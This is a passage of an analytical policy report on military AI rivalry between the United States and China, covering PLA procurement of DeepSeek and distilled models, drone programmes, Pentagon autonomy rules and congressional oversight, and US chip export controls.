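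McFaul and Bresnick give two more examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The supplier had to connect it to models from DeepSeek and others, and provide functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA evidently wanted to explore using language models for hacking. But a training range is a fairly safe place to do that, and the tender doesn't show that any unit has used DeepSeek against a real network.

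In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. The first three functions are much like what Pentagon staff get from GenAI.mil, but analysing flight paths and comparing images are closer to intelligence work, where an error could lead an officer to misjudge what an aircraft is doing. McFaul and Bresnick mention no accuracy requirement or acceptance test in this tender, but their article is about access to chips, so they would have had little reason to report one.

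*China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by the same researchers, went further than the study they had published a month earlier. It said that state media may oversell the PLA's new systems but "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering". Its first example is that the PLA "is developing" swarms of attack drones, which doesn't show that it has delivered any. The study had said that the tenders do not reveal whether the PLA adopted any of the results, and this more cautious claim is the better one. Hegseth's January memo likewise doesn't show that the Pentagon's seven projects succeeded.

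### DeepSeek in the PLA

Since early 2025 the PLA has shown a particular interest in DeepSeek's open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents from a period of about six months that specified tools based on them. Private companies won most of the contracts. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for Alibaba and iFlytek models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, reported that the PLA had adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

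An open-weight model suits an army well. Contractors can install it on a closed military network, adjust it for the job and run it on Chinese chips, although some units have asked for Nvidia chips. The developer also can't withdraw it. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract for Claude, but DeepSeek gave up that power when it published its models. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military. That may be true, but the tenders alone don't prove it, because a contractor can use the model without asking DeepSeek.

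In one paper, PLA researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that DeepSeek used about 40 percent less energy in training than models like GPT-4. Another PLA paper put its size at an eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training energy or size when it released the model, so both comparisons are partly guesswork. Sun describes a DeepSeek system at Xi'an Technological University that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task its makers estimated would take human planners 48 hours. That figure doesn't show how many of the assessments were right, and Maven's figure of 1,000 targets in a day has the same limitation.

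In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, BusinessWorld reported. The unveiling shows that a prototype exists but is little evidence that troops have it.

### American models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train their own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation from the end of July, describes more than 80 papers and patents on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases.

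The clearest example comes from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a model to summarise military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of computer code, then trained a Chinese model on these summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that the smaller models trained this way summarised code almost as well as GPT-3.5. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

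Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Reuters also describes two models that are closer to combat, one that recognises targets in simulated naval operations and one that processes images for drones. It says researchers used distillation to make these models small enough for military hardware, but does not say they were distilled from an American model. The headline finding is based on fewer than 80 cases, and the best-documented ones involve code summaries and content moderation.

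GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also old by 2026. Cheung points out that Chinese papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, so the PLA's current abilities are probably greater than these papers suggest. Anthropic warned that distillation can remove the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, though most of those safeguards would matter little in a model that only summarises code.

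### Doubts inside the PLA

PLA writers are less confident about AI than the tenders might suggest. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles to using it. Lack of data is a persistent problem. The PLA has not fought a war recently, so it has few recordings of real combat for a model to learn from. Wang and colleagues found researchers proposing wider data collection, common standards of measurement, artificial data and algorithms that need fewer examples. Artificial data helps only if the people who create it already know roughly what a war would look like.

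Trust in AI is another problem. PLA authors worry about models that produce false information, enemies who feed false signals to the models, and "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only what the system presents. Some also fear errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. The reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike was a similar problem.

The Jamestown Foundation found similar concerns about DeepSeek in particular. PLA researchers reported that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations at defence institutes found that response times varied and results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, but their samples were too small to support firm conclusions. At least some people in the Chinese system are therefore looking for the kinds of faults a good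 test should find, and publishing what they see.

The PLA's command culture makes these faults more worrying. Its leaders have long complained about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants decision-support software so much. In the Foreign Affairs article, they warn that the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of good officers. An officer who can't judge a situation is unlikely to notice when software gets it wrong. But leaders who don't trust their officers might be just as reluctant to let a machine decide. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, one of the writers RAND cites, argues that AI cannot take responsibility, so its users must understand its limits and be accountable for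 what they do with it.

### Purges and a falsified bid

Corruption also makes it harder to know what the PLA is getting. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees, won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts and had clearance for classified projects. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Sun takes this as evidence that the number of contracts is a poor measure of military capability, which seems right. However, the ban doesn't show that any of the company's products failed, and procurement officials evidently catch some fraud.

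Those officials have been working amid purges. Sun cites a database that, by March 2026, covered more than 100 purged generals and lieutenant generals, many of them removed over procurement corruption. In his view, the purges have hollowed out the offices that approve and oversee purchases while Xi continues to demand more AI. If so, weak checks on Chinese military AI could have more to do with domestic politics than with the United States. But the old approval system was also corrupt, so it is hard to say whether its checks were any better.

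Purchasing may not be particularly fast. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company told the South China Morning Post that long procurement cycles and strict cost controls made it hard to finance research for the military. The three-to-six-month deadlines in the tenders don't contradict this, because they start when a contract is signed. A company may wait much longer to get the contract, or to sell more than one prototype.

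### Testing rules and human control

Taipei Times (2025) reported that Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. Control could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. The air defence brigade's proposal for software that assigns its own strikes has no official status, but it would be hard to reconcile with the stricter meaning.

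The evidence on testing consists mostly of proposals. Researchers at a PLA army institute have developed a framework for rating the weaknesses of different AI systems. Supporters of DeepSeek within the PLA accept that the military must first verify its advantages, and they propose shared checks of models, watermarks for tracing them and stronger log-in procedures. Most of these measures would protect a model against tampering but would not help a commander judge how often its advice is wrong.

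China may well have strict internal rules on military use of AI. Tenders list what a product must do and journals publish what researchers think, so neither is likely to contain an order about who must approve a weapon. In the United States, auditors counted the posts that the testing office lost, judges published internal emails, and officials leaked the findings on Minab. The studies of the PLA contain nothing comparable. Even if Chinese safeguards had weakened many times, evidence of it would be very hard to find.

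Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors wrote little about AI escaping human control or causing a crisis to escalate, both of which come up often in Western writing. PLA researchers may discuss these subjects in classified papers, or consider them a matter for political leaders. The gap is still worrying because the PLA wants software to interpret foreign events and recommend a response.

### How much the United States explains

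Chinese military writers measure themselves against the United States, but they describe AI as an opportunity at least as much as a response to a threat. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wants AI to open "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Other researchers at the university warned that an unnamed "hegemonic country" would intervene abroad more readily once it had autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could start an arms race. An official PLA social media account criticised Google for loosening its limits on military work and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". None of these statements attributes a Chinese purchase to a particular American programme.

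The purchases suggest a closer connection to American programmes. The three CSET researchers found requests that looked very similar to the Pentagon's CJADC2 programme for linking command centres, and others for large numbers of cheap drones, as in the American Replicator initiative. The PLA may have copied these ideas, but it could also have arrived at them independently, because any large military has to connect its units and every army has watched the war in Ukraine. The work on detecting submarines is better evidence of rivalry, since the submarines that most worry Chinese planners are American.

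The rivalry with the United States helps to explain what the PLA buys. Without it, the PLA would probably still be buying AI for warehouses, base security and the surveillance of its own soldiers, but it would have less need to track submarines and satellites. It is unknown whether the rivalry has also made the PLA less careful, because there is no public record of how long similar projects took before 2023 or which checks they had to pass. No Chinese military AI system is known to have caused harm through a lack of testing, but a force that isn't at war has fewer chances to discover such a fault, and the PLA would be unlikely to announce one.

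The Chinese tenders have become an argument in Washington for moving faster. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA's short deadlines should encourage the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing and experiment faster. They also want better training for American operators and talks with Beijing about decision-support software. But officials could easily follow only the first part of this advice, and they would then be reacting to prototypes that may never have worked.

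## Drones and the rules for autonomous weapons

Some of the PLA's tenders for cheap drones resemble Replicator, an American programme that the Pentagon had presented as an answer to China. Drones are therefore the best place to look for signs that each country is reacting to the other. Both governments announce or display their drones in public, so the order of their moves can be traced. The Pentagon also has detailed rules for weapons that choose their own targets, so a weakened safeguard should be easier to notice with drones than in most military uses of AI.

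### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She argued that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The United States would counter it with cheap autonomous systems that commanders could accept losing. She wanted "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year, a small sum by its standards.

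Hicks based her whole case for Replicator on China, which Hegseth's 2026 AI memo never names. Hicks was responding to the size of China's forces, and would have had the same reason if the PLA had no AI. Replicator is good evidence that rivalry with China leads the Pentagon to buy autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence of a race in AI, because the Pentagon was using AI to offset China's advantage in numbers.

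The war in Ukraine also influenced what the programme bought. The first weapon the Pentagon publicly named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target). The United States had already supplied it to Ukraine.

By August 2025 the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. Some were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Engineers also struggled to write software that could control drones from several manufacturers at once. In a Navy test off California that July, one robot boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

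The Pentagon missed its public deadline, and the boats failed in a test, where failures do the least harm. Pressure from a named rival and a deadline therefore did not put thousands of half-finished weapons into service. The deadline may still have led officials to choose products before they were ready, but the result in this case was mostly delay.

### The programmes that followed

In July 2025 Hegseth signed a memo on "drone dominance", which let lower-ranking commanders buy small drones themselves. He wanted every Army squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific. He mainly cited Ukraine, where he said drones had caused most of that year's casualties, but the priority for Indo-Pacific units suggests he was thinking about China too.

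Two programmes then took over from Replicator. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, inherited its larger systems. A separate $1 billion programme, announced in December 2025, was to buy small attack drones in four rounds, with the price per drone falling from about $5,000 to $2,300 as the orders grew. In July 2026 Hegseth reorganised the work again and put unmanned systems under a single manager who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

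For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, compared with roughly $225 million the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost $92 billion more than the Pentagon requested for a set of priorities that includes drones and defences against them. The set also covers munitions, missile defence and shipbuilding, so the share for drones must be much smaller. The committee's overall total is slightly below the request, so it would have to find most of the extra money elsewhere in the defence budget.

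The committee names China first in a list of four adversaries, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. Three years after Hicks's speech, legislators still thought the Pentagon's main problem was slowness. The committee complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions" and says the armed forces have been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields.

### China's displays

If one country's move is a response to the other's, the work behind it should have started after the other country acted. Few of the best-known moves meet this condition.

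In November 2016 CETC, a Chinese state-owned company, showed a swarm of 67 drones. In January 2017 the Pentagon revealed that it had flown a swarm of 103 small drones, and five months later CETC flew 119. China did not get the idea of a swarm from the Pentagon's announcement, though CETC may have been trying to beat the American record with its second swarm.

The clearest report of the opposite effect concerns the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. The PLA displayed large unmanned submarines and unmanned aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters, which reportedly caused alarm in the Pentagon. But the US Air Force had already chosen two companies in April 2024 to build its own unmanned wingmen, and the first of these aircraft flew a week before the parade. The parade may have added urgency to the American programme and helped it win funding, but it can't have started it.

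Parades and television broadcasts are also poor evidence of what a weapon can do. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones that it said a single soldier could control. A broadcast like that does not show how the swarm would cope with jamming, bad weather or a defended target.

| Date | Country | Move | Was it an answer to the other country? |
|---|---|---|---|
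| June 2017 | China | CETC flies 119 drones | Perhaps in its size, but the work was older |
| August 2023 | United States | Replicator | Yes, to the size of China's forces |
| 2023–2024 | China | Tenders for large numbers of cheap drones | Possibly, if issued after August 2023 |
| July 2025 | United States | Memo on drone dominance | Partly, though Ukraine was the main evidence |
| September 2025 | China | Unmanned aircraft in the Beijing parade | No known American trigger |
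| September 2026 | United States | Autonomous Warfare Command | Hegseth cited Ukraine |

The Georgetown researchers who noticed that the PLA's tenders resembled Replicator studied documents from January 2023 onwards. Tenders from the first eight months cannot have been a response to Hicks's announcement of Replicator. Later ones may have been, but no known Chinese document links them to it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

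On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the largest change so far, an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) that is to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. It will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

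A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. The team's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule they issued on 30 November. The Pentagon must send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command must reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act in time.

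Hegseth presented the command as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said "Ukraine's lesson" was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". In June, at least three months before his speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

Project Agincourt is also meant to try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". Soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would work together in short cycles, and units near the front would make more of the decisions and control more of the money. Some faults should be found sooner, because the people using a drone would talk directly to the people who can repair it. But this approach could also produce many slightly different versions of a weapon. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy require new tests, and sometimes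 new approval from senior officials, when a system changes substantially, so they will be hard to follow if units change their software every few weeks.

### China or Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a good explanation for the American hurry, even without a Chinese rival. By 2024 Ukrainian factories were making drones by the million, and soldiers and engineers were constantly changing them to get around Russian jamming. Any army that watched would want similar weapons, and European armies with no prospect of fighting China are buying them too.

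Jamming also gives an army a strong reason to hand more decisions to the drone, because a pilot who loses the radio link loses the drone unless its software can finish the attack alone. The war between Ukraine and Russia led both countries to adopt autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course and identify targets after losing contact. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia had already gone further in February 2025 with the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and attack a target with no operator involved.

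The type of drone suggests which war the buyers are preparing for. A small attack drone with a range of ten or twenty kilometres suits a trench line in Ukraine, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a force preparing to fight China needs long-range aircraft, robot boats and unmanned submarines. The prospect of war with China therefore explains the more expensive half of the American programme fairly well, while the war in Ukraine explains most of the rush for small drones. Without China, the Pentagon would probably still have issued something like the July 2025 memo, but it would have had much less reason to start Replicator in 2023.

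### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a human watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

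Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

In the first review, the officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. The officials also check for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and its training work under realistic conditions, and that engineers can correct unwanted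 behaviour quickly.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive also defines fielding broadly enough to include prototypes that soldiers use in operations, so the fast-track purchases that often bypass the independent testing office still need the senior review.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

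- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

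The second exemption makes sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The first matters most for attack drones. The Switchblade 600 can pursue a target by itself if it loses contact with its operator, but it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if an operator chose the target.

Some drones could fall into either category. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each one attacks. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon if the military let it attack without that decision. The directive covers this case by requiring commanders to get approval before using a weapon in a new way, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a unit had got it.

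The definition of a target can also be difficult to apply. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security warns that somebody could stretch this to cover any armoured vehicle, but the directive's glossary rules that out, since even a single model of tank is too general. In Just Security's other example, a commander sends a swarm after a formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a human selected them.

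The directive covers weapon systems, so it applies less directly to software that only helps people choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would matter for programs like Maven, whose reported weaknesses in Iran were unrelated to the missiles.

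### No rule that a human must be in the loop

People often say that American policy requires a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that humans can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling a weapon manually. For example, a commander can study an area, decide that a weapon is lawful and suitable there, and release it to find its own targets. The limit that Anthropic wanted for Claude was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy.

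A flexible rule is useful because a weapon that intercepts missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than one that hunts vehicles near a town. The US government has also argued that identifying targets automatically could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so two officials could approve very different weapons under the same rule.

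According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, an argument China could also make.

### Waivers and a thin record

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skipped the three signatures would still need realistic tests. Emil Michael, the official who signs for research and engineering, also heads the board that Hegseth created to remove barriers to AI, including reviews like this one.

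Congress has tried to oversee the Pentagon's autonomous weapons by adding reporting requirements to the annual defence policy act. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), describes three requirements. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added an annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

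It is unclear how often officials have used the review. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or the exemptions and waivers had covered them all. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still staying quiet about such reviews in October 2023. If officials have rarely applied the review, it may not have delayed many weapons, which weakens the case for removing it to gain speed, but it may also have protected fewer people than its wording suggests.

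### The revision due in September

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. No new version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it. The law requires it to inform Congress of changes, but not the public. The 2023 version was public, so withholding the new one would be a change of practice.

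Without the text, nobody outside the government can tell whether the rules have become looser. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS he feared it would move too fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy could be out of date within six months and that its writers must consider what adversaries are doing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and was partly defending his own work, was less worried. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, because soldiers don't want drones that hit the wrong target. He still wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

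### The Senate's attempt to write the rules into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to regulate autonomous weapons in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished drafting on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that most of the language came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors were trying to set rules for these weapons without discouraging them.

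The bill would turn the senior review into a legal requirement. It would also make "human judgment" more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting.

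The requirement that an operator be able to stop a weapon could become the most difficult of these rules. Armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, who then can't stop it. A strict reading of the rule might exclude the drones that would be most useful against a capable enemy, though a looser reading might accept a drone that shuts itself down after a set time.

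The bill gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent testing office, which Hegseth had already cut by about half. Liang adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds. If Congress approved both the bill and the budget request, the office would have to evaluate some of the hardest weapons to test, with far less money than before.

The House committee's shorter version required the Pentagon to update its own policy and left most of the details to officials. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text based on both bills. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. The senior review remains only a Pentagon policy until a bill becomes law.

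## US controls on chips and models going to China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the most direct attempt by either country to slow the other's AI development, but the US government has repeatedly tightened and loosened them. The defence bill that may write the rules for autonomous weapons into law may also limit chip sales to China.

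### Why the controls apply to chips

Building a frontier model takes data, skilled people, good methods and a great deal of computing power. Data and methods cross borders easily, but chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that a government can count, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US also claims legal authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict chips that never enter the country.

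The official reason for the controls is military. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, argued that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule on data centres, repeats the concern that foreign adversaries want advanced chips and supercomputers. But the controls cover civilian buyers too, because a model that a Chinese company trains for its customers can end up in a military unit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for civilian and military frontier models.

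### How the rules work

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

An exporter needs a licence to send China a chip above the threshold. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless they have a special reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", they consider each application without a default answer.

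The first rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but were otherwise as fast. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and restricted any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below that threshold.

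| Date | Decision | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Threshold of 4,800 TPP | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | H20 sales halted | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
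| November 2026 | Licences for renting out chips abroad | Tighter |

The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), sets several conditions for selling H200-class chips to China:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- The exporter may ship China at most half as many of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.
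- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the chips must not go to a prohibited military user.

Officials can check most of these conditions without leaving the United States, for example by testing a chip's speed in a laboratory. The exception is military use, which the controls were originally meant to prevent. Laboratory tests cannot show how a chip will be used in a Chinese data centre.

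### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China.

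Within nine months of blocking the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, the Trump administration licensed the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

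The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

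Beijing was the main obstacle by then. It let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and under its own case-by-case licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese chips already led the domestic market. Nvidia's licensed sales to China still reached $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

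### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country's data centre. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. It quoted an export lawyer who thought some of this training may have taken place abroad.

The Biden administration had tried to deal with the problem through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

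The replacement came on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. The limit also applies to groups of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

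Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though not for most sales to American companies there. The rule on renting exempts systems for recommending products and posts, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Licensed sales at the third quarter's rate would total less than $10 billion a year. The indirect trade therefore appears to have been much larger than the licensed trade, although the two figures aren't fully comparable because the rule may also deter customers with no link to China.

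### A scandal and a summit

The November rule followed a scandal rather than any known advance in Chinese AI. Huang had resigned the week before, after admitting an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Reports then emerged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts.

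BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS itself had not written.

President Trump was also leaving to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week, and Reuters observed that he often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings. The scandal explains the timing better than the US–China rivalry does, because the rivalry had existed throughout the 18 months in which the administration left the gap open. Officials did give the rivalry as a reason. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

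On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China, although the US government still permitted it. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Asian firms on its list of restricted companies. By the end of the month Jensen Huang was back in charge of Nvidia. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Trump had vouched for him. Huang had defended sales to China for years, so Nvidia could well resume them.

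Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. Three chip measures were already candidates for the defence bill before Huang resigned, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain. The defence bill had not become law by early December.

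### China's countermeasures

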